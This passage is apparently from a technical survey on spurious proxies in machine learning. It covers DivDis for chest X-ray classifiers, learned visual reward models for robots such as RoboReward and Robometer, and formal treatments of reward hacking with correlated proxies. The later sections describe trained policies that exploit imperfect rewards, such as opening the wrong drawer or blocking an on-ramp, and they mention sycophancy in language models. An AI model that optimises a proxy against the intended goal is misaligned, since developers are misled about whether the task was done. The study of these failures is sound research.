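1. Collect labelled X-rays in which tubes and collapsed lungs always occur together. Also collect unlabelled X-rays from the patients the system will serve, including some with an untreated pneumothorax.
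2. Build a network with shared early layers and two or more output layers, called heads. Train every head to match the labels.
3. On the unlabelled X-rays, penalise the mutual information between the heads' answers, so that knowing one head's answer says little about another's.
4. Penalise a head if its share of positive answers on the unlabelled X-rays is far from the expected share. Otherwise a head could satisfy step 3 by giving the same answer every time.
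5. Find the unlabelled X-rays on which the heads disagree most, and ask a radiologist to label a few of them.
6. Keep the head that agrees best with the radiologist.

Steps 2 to 4 happen together, by minimising

Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

Here CE is the cross-entropy of head fᵢ on the labelled images, I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, and KL measures how far the distribution of a head's predictions is from the expected distribution p(y). The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties.

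Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't be enough, because one head could detect tubes and another could give the opposite answer on every unlabelled image, and both would still rely on the tube. Step 3 rules this pair out because each head's answer determines the other's, which makes their mutual information as high as possible.

If this works, one head bases its prediction on the lung and the other on the tube, so they disagree about an untreated patient. The radiologist's label for that patient can then be used to choose between them. This resembles Yudkowsky's proposal to ask the designers about a hypothetical case, but uses a real image.

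Lee and colleagues removed every conflict case from the labelled Waterbirds images. DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy with two heads and 16 additional labels, compared with 34.8% for two heads trained without the penalties. On composite pictures that paired a digit with a car or a truck, one label was enough to pick the right head. The method therefore needs very few additional labels, and nobody has to name the proxy. But the unlabelled images must include conflict cases, and the annotator must be able to label them correctly.

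DivDis did much worse on the standard version of CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for JTT. One possible reason is that step 3 is too strict. Hair colour and gender are correlated in CelebA, so a perfect hair classifier and a perfect gender classifier would not make independent predictions. The penalty may therefore push a head away from the correct rule.

### Several proxies, or one that can't be separated

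The number of groups grows quickly with the number of proxies. A yes-or-no target and five yes-or-no proxies give 64 groups, many of which will be nearly empty. Müller and Berens tested one known proxy at a time, as did Delzer and Bender, so we can infer little from their scores about what happens when a classifier can switch to another proxy, as the networks that predicted diet from knee X-rays did. Marked regions and ClArC are also limited when there are several proxies, because each proxy needs its own marks or labels.

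The methods that guess groups find only the proxies that affect the first model's mistakes or features. On the speech recordings, CHORD improved worst-group accuracy under all five groupings tested, from an average of 59.6% to 67.0%, which is some evidence in its favour. CFKD's generator is meant to change a different feature in each altered version, which should help with several proxies, but the comparison above, where it succeeded, had one planned proxy per dataset. DivDis can fail if its two heads learn different proxies, because the radiologist then picks the better of two wrong rules. More heads make this less likely, but choosing between them takes more labels.

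Some proxies can't vary independently of the target. In the drawer task, the middle drawer can't slide open without some drawer sliding open, so one of the four groups is empty and image editing can't fill it. But the upper drawer can open while the middle one stays shut, so balancing the three possible groups can still teach a model the difference. Disentanglement would be unsuitable, because a correct answer about the middle drawer necessarily carries information about whether any drawer has moved. P-ClArC has a similar problem, since removing "a drawer has moved" from the features could remove part of the target.

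The ambiguity does no harm if target and proxy always match wherever the system will work. It is difficult to handle when the two will differ in use but the developers can't obtain or imitate those cases beforehand, so none of the five additions is available.

### Group labels in the validation data

A common objection to methods described as needing no group labels is that researchers often use such labels to tune them. JTT, for example, has settings for how long to train the first model and how much weight to give the examples it misclassifies. Choosing the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data requires group labels for that data.

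In the figures Lee and colleagues collected, choosing settings by average accuracy instead lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both results are below those of ordinary training in the first table above. DivDis fell much less on Waterbirds, from 85.6% to 81.0%, and did not fall on CelebA, where it was poor either way.

Such methods are still useful despite this objection, because labelling the groups in a validation set takes less work than labelling them in all the training data. But those labels should be counted as part of the labelling the method requires, and the validation set needs enough images from the rare groups. With two images in a group, accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A classifier that guesses at random gets both right a quarter of the time, so among 20 independent guessers at least one is almost certain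 to score 100%. Delzer and Bender ran into this problem when they tuned P-ClArC on one version of the hair-colour portraits. Validation accuracy was highest when they removed the proxy near the start of the network, but removing it in the middle worked better on the test images.

The objection largely does not apply to CHORD. Li and colleagues used the final classifier instead of choosing the best one seen during training. When they swapped the roles of hair colour and gender on CelebA without changing the settings, worst-group accuracy still rose from 87.2% to 96.0%.

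However, CHORD retrains its last layer on the labelled validation images, which can contain information that the training images lack. Lee and colleagues removed the conflict cases from the Waterbirds training set and used the validation set as their source of such cases. On CelebA, at least, access to the validation images doesn't explain CHORD's gain. When Li and colleagues guessed the groups from the first model's errors and only balanced them in retraining, worst-group accuracy was 44.4%. It was 82.3% with the same kind of guess and CHORD's check on which outliers to keep.

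## How rewards are computed from camera images

In a real kitchen, no simulator measures how far each drawer has moved, so someone has to score every attempt, fit sensors to the furniture or write a rule that computes the reward from camera images. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, mention rules that detect a successful placement by tracking coloured pixels in part of the image, which means they reward a proxy from the start.

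A visual reward model can score camera images, but suitable training data are hard to find. People record most robot demonstrations to teach policies by imitation, so nearly all of them show successes. Examples of failure have to come from other sources, and the choice of failures largely determines which proxies for success the model can rely on.

### Success classifiers trained on goal images

The simplest method is to train a classifier to distinguish images of the finished task from other images, and to use its output as the reward. If the classifier stays fixed, the policy can exploit it, because training moves the policy towards any images that score highly, including images unlike any in the classifier's training set, for which the classifier's output was never constrained.

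Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, addressed this by adding the policy's own states to the negatives as training went on. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the best possible classifier outputs

D(s) = p₊(s) / (p₊(s) + p₋(s)),

where p₊(s) and p₋(s) are the frequencies of state s among the goal images and the negatives. Suppose the classifier can't distinguish a certain failure from 1% of the goal images. If that failure makes up only 0.01% of the negatives, it gets a score of 0.99. Once it makes up half of them, because the policy has started to produce it, the score falls to 0.02.

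This method produces negative examples involving the wrong object without anyone planning them. If a robot keeps opening the upper drawer by mistake, images of the open upper drawer become negatives. But the robot's real successes also become negatives. If the policy eventually produced exactly the states in the goal images, the best classifier would give all of them a score of 0.5. The classifier also has to be trained for each task and updated along with the policy.

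### Prompting an off-the-shelf VLM

A pretrained VLM needs no goal images, because it can already connect the words "middle drawer" with pictures. Developers give it the instruction and frames from an attempt, and ask whether the robot succeeded. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) compares several variations. TOPReward uses the probability that the VLM assigns to the word "true". GVL prompts the VLM for the percentage of the task that is complete in each frame, and shuffles the frames so that the VLM can't simply give later ones a higher number.

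Gumbsch and colleagues trained a policy on a VLM's yes-or-no answers in Assemble-Nut, a simulated task in which a robot arm must pick up a nut and fit it onto a peg. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the policy never completed the task. The VLM often classified attempts as successful when the robot had only picked up the nut. Every successful attempt includes this step, so it is a natural proxy for finishing.

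Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM unchanged and rewrites the instruction before policy training begins. It takes a few demonstrations and cuts each into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive moments. A person has marked when the task is complete, so every clip has a correct answer. A second VLM sees some of the first one's mistakes and proposes a new wording, which replaces the old one if it scores better on

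TNR + 0.01 × TPR.

TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the VLM correctly rejects, and TPR is the share of finished ones that it correctly accepts. The researchers give TPR a small weight because they worry much more about false positives (failures scored as successes) than false negatives (successes scored as failures). With this weighting, a wording that makes the VLM answer "no" every time scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, higher than the 0.99 for one that recognises every success but wrongly accepts 2% of unfinished clips. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely finds a better wording once it reaches one that always produces "no", so they run it several times from different starting points.

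The paper reports that the method produced better policies in simulation than other VLM rewards did, and that it was used successfully on a real robot. But every clip comes from a demonstration with the right object, so a wording that ignored the object's identity could still get a perfect score. The method therefore can't be relied on to prevent wrong-object failures.

### RoboReward

Developers can also fine-tune a VLM on scored robot videos from many tasks and then use it to score attempts at new tasks. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3-VL. The fine-tuned models score a whole attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). The researchers chose graded scores after a test in simulation, where policies learned considerably faster from a learned progress score than from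 a learned success-or-failure score.

Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million successful demonstrations from many laboratories. The researchers used these to create examples of failure in two ways.

The same robot video can be paired with new instructions, and its reward changes with the instruction. If the robot put a pepper into a pot on the stove, the video should get a 5 for the instruction to do that. It should get partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf", since the robot did move the pepper, and a 1 for "clean the pot on the stove". A vision-language model (VLM) describes the video and plans the new instructions, a language model writes them, and the VLM then checks the scores.

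They also kept the instruction but cut the video short, so the clip ends while the pepper is still on its way to the pot.

After relabelling, the same video appears with both high and low scores, so the video alone can't predict the score. But if relabelling were the only source of failures, every original instruction from these demonstrations would have a 5 and every machine-written one a lower score. The model could then learn to predict the score from the writing style. Shortened videos counter this by giving some of the original instructions low scores too.

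Lee and colleagues added attempts from RoboArena, a collection of real policy evaluations that people had scored, for a total of 45,072 training examples. They then trained the smaller model on different parts of the data. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the predicted and correct scores, on their test set RoboRewardBench:

| Training data for the 4B model | All sources | RoboArena only |
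|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and unaltered demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| With changed instructions added | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| With shortened videos added as well | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Fine-tuning the model without the artificial failures made it much worse overall than not fine-tuning it, probably because every demonstration had the top score of 5, so the model could predict that score from the look of a demonstration dataset. Similarly, when all the positive X-rays used to train the COVID-19 networks came from one source, the networks could predict a positive label from the look of that source's images.

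### Robometer

Robometer, the model built by Liang and colleagues, also starts from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, but it scores every frame and learns from over a million recordings. Its loss is the sum of three parts:

- **Progress.** In a successful demonstration with T frames, frame t has the target t/T. The model outputs a probability for each of ten levels of progress.
- **Success.** For each frame, the model predicts whether the task is complete.
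- **Preference.** The model sees two videos and one instruction, and predicts which video carries out the instruction better.

The preference loss makes failed attempts usable for training without a person labeling how far each one got, because the loss only requires a failure to rank below a success at the same task.

In a demonstration, later frames always have higher progress targets, so a model could do well just by estimating how long the robot had been moving. Liang and colleagues counter this by rewinding videos. They play part of a demonstration forwards and then backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and lower the targets during the reversed part so that elapsed time no longer reliably predicts progress. They also use the same number of frames for every video so that the model can't infer a video's quality from its length.

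The arm's position at the end of a demonstration is another proxy for task completion. The people steering the robots often move the arm back to a neutral position before they stop recording, so a resting arm tends to coincide with a finished task. For each data source, the researchers looked at ten recordings to estimate when the task was finished, and gave all later frames the full score. The training data therefore includes completed tasks both before and after the arm has returned. The arm's position and the state of the task would conflict if a robot returned to rest without doing anything.

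To make the model use the instruction, Liang and colleagues pair videos of two different tasks and give the model the instruction for one of them. They train it to prefer the video that matches the instruction and to predict zero progress for the other. In half of these pairs, both videos come from the same dataset, to keep the model from relying on a dataset's general look.

### The same action on another object

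Each set of negatives rules out some wrong answers and leaves others possible:

| Negative examples | Error they count against | Error they can leave untouched |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own states | Rewarding what the policy does now | Rewarding failures it has yet to produce |
| Same video, new instruction (RoboReward) | Ignoring the instruction | Ignoring the object, if the action or destination changes too |
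| Shortened video (RoboReward, Demo2Reward) | Rewarding an unfinished attempt | Rewarding a finished attempt on the wrong object |
| Video of a different task (Robometer) | Rewarding unrelated behaviour | Rewarding the same action on a neighbouring object |
| Failed attempt at the same task (Robometer) | Rewarding drops, misses and stalls | Rewarding skilful work on the wrong object, if no recording shows it |
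| Rewound video (Robometer) | Treating elapsed time as progress | Treating progress on the wrong object as progress |

The drawer task needs a hard negative that shows the robot opening the upper drawer when the instruction names the middle one. The scene, the motion and the verb all match, so scoring it correctly requires checking which drawer moved.

RoboReward's relabelling could produce this example by keeping a video of the upper drawer and changing one word of the instruction, but its prompts conflict on such cases. The planning prompt gives handling a completely different object as a possible reason for a score of 1. For scores of 3 and 4, it requires the same object as before and specifically warns against switching from a cabinet to an upper cabinet door. The checking prompt lists a wrong object as an example of a 1 in one place and of a 3 in another. It also instructs the VLM to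 reject any example where the instruction names a different object from the one in the video. Applied literally, that rule would remove every wrong-object negative, and it is unclear how many survive.

Robometer's pairs have a different weakness, because Liang and colleagues don't require the two videos to show the same scene. If the instruction is to open the middle drawer and the other video shows a robot folding a towel, the model can reject the video without having to recognize a drawer. Pairs from the same dataset will sometimes differ only in the object, and Liang and colleagues included one dataset partly because its scenes contain similar objects, such as a lighter and a darker tray. But such pairs arise by chance and may be a small part of the total.

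Robometer's recorded failures help only if they include the right kind, such as picking up the wrong object. Some come from real policies, which may well have made that mistake. Others are simulated demonstrations replayed with random noise added to each action, and these mostly show clumsy movement.

If a dataset has several tasks in one scene, a developer could create the missing negatives with little effort by swapping the instructions of two recordings that show the same action on different objects. The developer would need to check the swapped pairs, because an instruction such as "open the drawer" may be true of both recordings.

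### Accuracy on recorded attempts

RoboRewardBench contains 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot. Lee and colleagues tested 22 VLMs on it, including their own two. These are some of the results, again as MAE:

| Model | All sources | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
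| Qwen3-VL 8B, not fine-tuned | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

For comparison, if all five scores were equally common, answering 3 every time would give an error of 1.2. Four of the 22 models did worse. The general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Liang and colleagues later trained a version of Robometer on RoboReward's data alone, and its error was 0.75, lower than that of RoboReward's model of the same size.

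Readers have some reason to be cautious about GPT-5 mini's second place, because the same model planned and checked the benchmark's artificial failures. A person reviewed every test example and discarded those with a wrong score, but saw GPT-5 mini's reasoning while doing so. On the RoboArena attempts, which people originally scored, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the much smaller Qwen3-VL 8B.

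Average error also doesn't distinguish a few large mistakes from many small ones. A model that scores five attempts out of six correctly and gives the sixth a 5 instead of a 1 has an MAE of 0.67, practically the same as RoboReward 8B's. A model that is one point off on two thirds of attempts has the same MAE, but the first model would be far more dangerous as a reward.

Errors also vary widely between data sources. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one collection of pick-and-place tasks and 1.39 on videos of two arms handling a towel. On the towel videos and on one set of household tasks, it did worse than the same Qwen model without fine-tuning.

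Lee and colleagues show mistakes made by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained for robotics. In one video, the gripper slips to the side of a drawer handle and the drawer stays shut, but the model gives a 5. When the researchers asked for a description, the model described the fingers closing around the handle and pulling. In another video, the drawer opens but the model gives a 2, and its description ends just before the grasp. The model apparently filled in the usual course of events in the first video and missed the end of the second. It also gave a 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel.

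Liang and colleagues tested their model, Robometer, on new recordings from scenes absent from its training data, and some of the robots were also new to it. One of their measures is the correlation between the score a model gives each frame and the frame's position in the video, computed on successful attempts. Robometer reached 0.94 and RoboReward 0.88. This is a weak test, since a score that only counted frames would reach 1. A version of Robometer trained only to predict progress got 0.93 but was poor at telling good attempts from bad ones.

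A more useful measure is Kendall's τ, which for pairs of attempts at the same task is the share ranked correctly minus the share ranked in the wrong order. The progress-only version reached 0.31. Adding the preference loss raised this to 0.54, and adding recorded failures raised it to 0.64. If there are no ties, 0.64 means that about 82% of pairs are in the right order. RoboReward's two models reached 0.50 and 0.47. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them because their five-point scores produce more ties and because Liang and colleagues ran them on single frames, although the models were trained on whole videos.

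Robometer's τ fell from 0.64 to 0.59 when only the failed attempts were removed from its negatives, to 0.56 when only the mismatched instructions were removed, and to 0.48 when only the rewound videos were removed. The measure compares attempts at one task and doesn't count wrong-object failures separately, so these results don't show that rewinding protects best against them.

Other tests also provide little evidence about them. Robometer picked the right video in 97.6% of pairs with different tasks, but the two videos in a pair could come from different scenes. In a test of failure detection on 100 attempts, it had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed failures and false alarms) of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward 4B. Half of the failures were drops, spills and the like, and the other half were stalled attempts.

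The wording of the instruction can also affect the score, so rewording it for convenience may change the reward. On a coffee-making video, Robometer's progress estimate stalled and sometimes fell when the instruction was just "Make coffee", but rose steadily when it spelled out the steps.

### False positives and false negatives in training

In Liang and colleagues' experiments, a real robot had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. It succeeded in 20% of trials before training, 85% after training with rewards from Robometer, and 55% after training with rewards from RoboReward 4B. They attribute the difference to RoboReward frequently giving top scores for the wrong behaviour, such as picking up another object. A top score also ended the attempt, so the robot was rewarded for the wrong behaviour and never went on to the bowl.

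This evidence comes from the competing model's developers, and the two rewards differed in other ways, such as how often they gave feedback. But the evidence does fit the gap in RoboReward's negative examples. Retraining RoboReward with wrong-object examples would show whether that gap is the cause.

False positives do particular harm early in training, when failures are most common. If a robot succeeds in 5 out of 100 attempts and a reward model misjudges 10% of successes and 10% of failures, the model rewards 4.5 successes and 9.5 failures on average, so about two thirds of the rewarded attempts are failures. A stricter model that misses half the successes but accepts only 1% of failures rewards 2.5 successes and about one failure. The robot gets fewer rewards from the stricter model, but most of them are for successes. By the time the robot succeeds in 80% of attempts, even the first model's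 rewards are 97% correct.

Random false positives add noise, but repeated false positives for the same behavior can teach the policy that behavior. Suppose a robot is meant to open the middle drawer and succeeds in 20% of tries, but can open the upper drawer, which is already ajar, in 90%. The reward model gives a reward of 1 for 90% of real successes and for a share α of upper-drawer openings, and gives nothing for other failures. The average reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for trying the middle drawer and 0.9α for trying the upper one, so the wrong drawer has the higher average reward once α exceeds 20%. Without false positives, the middle drawer would have the higher average reward even if the reward model missed most of the successes. Luo and colleagues' drawer policy faced a similar choice.

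A stricter threshold for accepting an attempt can reduce false positives, but only those that score lower than real successes. Liang and colleagues counted an attempt as successful when Robometer's success probability exceeded 0.6, a threshold that could be raised. For RoboReward they already required 5 out of 5, so no stricter threshold could exclude an attempt that scored 5 with the wrong object.

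False negatives matter when successes are so rare that the policy needs every one to learn, or when a false negative blocks the next step. In another of Liang and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put on the lid. It could start on the lid only after the reward model had classified the corn step as a success, so a model that always missed that success would have kept the robot from practising with the lid. False negatives can also be systematic. If the gripper hides the handle whenever the robot uses its most reliable grasp, and the model gives those attempts low scores, training will move the policy towards a worse grasp that leaves the handle visible.

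## What optimisation does to an imperfect visual reward

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more common, whether or not the scores are accurate. Reward hacking means optimising a proxy for the intended outcome until that outcome gets worse or an unintended one increases. The most useful formal definition covers only the first case, and the drawer task is an example of the second.

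### When a correlated reward stops being a good guide

Reward hacking is hard to define. A fall in the true reward during training isn't enough to show it, because rewarding the exact opposite of what the designer wanted would also cause a fall, and such a reward was never a reasonable stand-in. A policy that ends up mediocre hasn't necessarily hacked its reward either. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, address both problems by judging both the stand-in reward and the trained policy relative to a base policy, which represents the ordinary behaviour the designer had in mind.

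Let R be the true reward, which the training algorithm never sees, and R̃ the reward it does see. R̃ is an r-correlated proxy if it has a correlation of r > 0 with R over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for R̃ has

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R),

where J(π, R) is the policy's expected return under R.

The definition allows R̃ and R to differ by any amount in situations the base policy rarely reaches. In one of the paper's examples, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic that joins a highway. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. Under normal driving, a higher average speed goes with a shorter commute. But a policy trained on average speed parks its cars on the on-ramp, so that the highway flows freely while the drivers behind them are stuck. Human drivers almost never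 do this, so the mismatch between speed and commuting time did not show up in their driving.

Earlier definitions were too strict to cover such cases. Under one, a proxy was "unhackable" only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. Another required the two rewards to stay within a fixed distance of each other everywhere, a condition the blocked on-ramp case violates.

### A penalty for leaving familiar behaviour

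Since the correlation holds where the base policy goes, one remedy is to keep the new policy nearby. Laidlaw and colleagues measure distance with the χ² divergence between occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure μ records how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting slightly less. The divergence is

χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base) = E_π[ μ_π / μ_base − 1 ],

so it becomes very large when the new policy often does something that the base policy almost never did.

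Their main theorem gives a minimum for the true improvement. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let g be the new policy's gain in proxy reward and G its gain in true reward. If the new policy visits only states and actions that the base policy also visits at least sometimes, then

G ≥ (1/r) · ( g − √((1 − r²) χ²) ).

The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the base policy, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy at distance χ² from the base policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

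For example, suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by 0.9 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 4 for the same proxy gain, the lower bound is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen.

The theorem suggests maximising the proxy return minus λ√χ², with λ equal to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). The researchers estimate the divergence with an extra network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. For language models, developers commonly use a different measure of distance between probability distributions, the KL divergence, and apply it to the policies' choices of action instead.

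The first difference is that it covers where the actions lead. In a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy can stay close to the base policy's choices by giving only slightly less insulin at each step, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action choices alone can't, in general, guarantee an improvement in true reward.

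The χ² divergence also increases more than the KL divergence when a policy makes a rare behaviour much more common. If a policy raises a behaviour's frequency from 1% to 50%, the KL divergence is about 1.6 and the χ² divergence about 24.

The researchers tested the penalties in five settings. In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out their political cost. The language model learns from a small reward model, and a larger one plays the part of the true reward. In the tomato task, a robot should water plants, but the proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler from which all the plants appear to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better:

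| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL on actions | Proxy, χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

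Every unpenalised policy ended below its base policy, so all five are cases of reward hacking by the definition. The χ² penalty prevented this in all five. In the insulin task, it achieved 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it achieved only about 11%.

These results use the best penalty strength in each setting, and choosing it requires the true reward. The theorem gives a value for λ, but computing it requires r, which also depends on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards, yet the theorem's guaranteed minimum never rises above zero.

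Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the penalty relies on one particular proxy. They instead train the policy to do well under the worst reward that has correlation r with the proxy. In the notation above, this worst case is

G = r g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

With the same numbers as before, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.375 to 0.46 standard deviations. They report that their policies beat those of Laidlaw and colleagues on worst-case reward in every environment tested, as one would expect, since the method optimises it. They also report higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations, though a designer still has to choose r.

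### Training the drawer policy on a learned reward

In their drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues tested what happens when the reward comes from one of the visual reward models described in the previous section. They used a diffusion policy, which produces movements by starting from random numbers and removing the noise step by step. Before reinforcement learning, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the upper drawer instead, a wrong-object failure, in 14.1%.

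Each training run consisted of 40 rounds of 126 attempts. Five runs used Robometer's estimate of the probability of success as the reward. Five others used the simulator's own measure, which is how far the middle drawer ended up open, and differed in nothing else. The researchers also made three runs with RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter model and three with the full training recipe that Robometer's developers recommend. The table shows the change in percentage points. Its last column counts every attempt that opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm, including successful ones:

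| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's own recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| Simulator's true signal | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

Wrong-object failures rose in every run with a learned reward. They also rose by 1.6 points under the true signal, but that is small enough to be chance. Luo and colleagues repeated the Robometer comparison with three more runs per reward on a second machine. Over all eight runs, the difference was 8.3 points (95% interval 5.0 to 11.6), so the reward must be the cause.

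A developer without the simulator's measurements could easily miss this, because the success rate rose and Robometer's overall accuracy at separating successes from failures looked good. The accuracy looked good because most failures were clumsy and got low scores.

In a separate set of drawer attempts, Robometer's success probability exceeded the recipe's threshold of 0.6 in 73% of successful attempts and 89% of wrong-object failures. Robometer therefore has the same error that Liang and colleagues found in RoboReward.

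Luo and colleagues tested whether Robometer's scores depend on which drawer the instruction names by rescoring the same recordings with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores of drawer-opening attempts fell to about 0.01, so the scores do depend on the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while attempts that had opened the top one averaged only 0.60. RoboReward also scored the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin.

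The researchers also tested a second starting policy, in a different drawer layout. Training with Robometer raised its success by 8.4 points and its wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. Training with the true signal raised success by 13.3 points and reduced wrong-object failures by 1.6 points. Across the five Robometer runs, 302 clumsy failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. This second policy is a less clean test because earlier training had exposed it to both reward models.

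They then ran the policies from the first starting point on a real robot arm, without any further training, in a copy of the simulated scene at full scale. Each row of the table covers 120 trials:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's true signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

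The two trained policies differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 25.0. The trials therefore confirm the direction of the effect, but its size on real hardware remains quite uncertain.

CriticHack is an October 2026 preprint, and nobody seems to have published a reply or an independent replication yet. It covers two tasks and uses small policies, each trained on a single task. Large VLAs might start with fewer wrong-object failures or learn differently from the same reward.

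### Why success and failure can grow together

A simplified model of training explains the result. Let τ be an execution, r(τ) its reward and π₀ the initial policy. Suppose that training finds the policy π that maximises

E_π[ r(τ) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π/π₀) under π, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. Define a reweighted version of the initial policy,

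π*(τ) = π₀(τ) e^{r(τ)/β} / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π*. It produces the same executions as before, but multiplies the probability of each by a factor proportional to e^{r/β}.

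Now let c be a class of outcomes, such as wrong-object failures, with an initial share p₀(c). When β is large, which means weak optimisation, e^{r/β} is close to 1 + r/β, and the new share is approximately

p₀(c) · [ 1 + (mean reward of c − mean reward of all executions) / β ].

An outcome therefore becomes more frequent exactly when its mean reward is above the overall mean. (Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work found the same condition for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear.)

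Before training, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts together, so the remaining failures, the clumsy ones, must have averaged about 0.18. Weak optimisation makes successes and wrong-object failures more common at nearly the same relative rate, because their mean scores are above the overall mean by similar amounts (0.32 and 0.29). For every 100 fewer clumsy failures, there are about 57 more successes and 43 more wrong-object failures.

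A reward model can make the policy open the wrong drawer more often without ranking it above the right one. Robometer ranked successes slightly higher on average, but this had little effect because training compared both outcomes mainly with attempts that achieved nothing.

The model also gives rough estimates of the size of these changes. Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial attempts until the average reward had risen by as much as it did in training. They estimated 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures, and the measured changes over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. These estimates are not true predictions, because they use the reward gain measured after training, and they can be far off. With a different reward and the second starting policy, the method estimated 33 points more success, but the policy gained 16. One reason is that reweighting can only change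 how often the policy's existing behaviours occur, while training also produces new ones.

Strong optimisation is different because e^{r/β} then favours the very highest scores, so the result depends on which outcomes achieve them. Luo and colleagues tested this with a policy that could only choose among 24 fixed sets of starting noise. In one run, training on Robometer's reward lowered the success rate, as in the traffic example. Successes fell from 12 to 4 in 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A policy with the same 24 choices, trained on the true signal, succeeded 54 times.

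### A failure that the definition misses

Robometer's score is a correlated proxy for success in the drawer task. If each attempt counts as a single step, the means above imply a correlation of at least 0.31. The success rate was higher after the main training runs, so by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, no reward hacking occurred, even though the policy opened the wrong drawer almost twice as often.

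One could answer that success rate was the wrong choice of true reward, since opening another drawer may be worse than opening none. Suppose a success is worth 1, a wrong-object failure costs c, and any other failure is worth 0. The change in true reward is then

0.102 − 0.109c,

which is negative once c exceeds about 0.94. The definition now classifies the same training run as hacking. But if c exceeds about 1.35, Robometer's score no longer has a positive correlation with the true reward, so it isn't a proxy in their sense at all, and the definition again doesn't apply.

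The verdict therefore depends on the penalty c, which designers seldom write down. Counting wrong-object failures separately avoids this problem, because their increase is clear whatever the value of c.

### Three predictions on a stacking task

The reweighting rule needs only the initial policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could test it in advance. In their second task, a robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube nearby is either nearly the same red or clearly blue, and stacking the decoy counts as a wrong-object failure.

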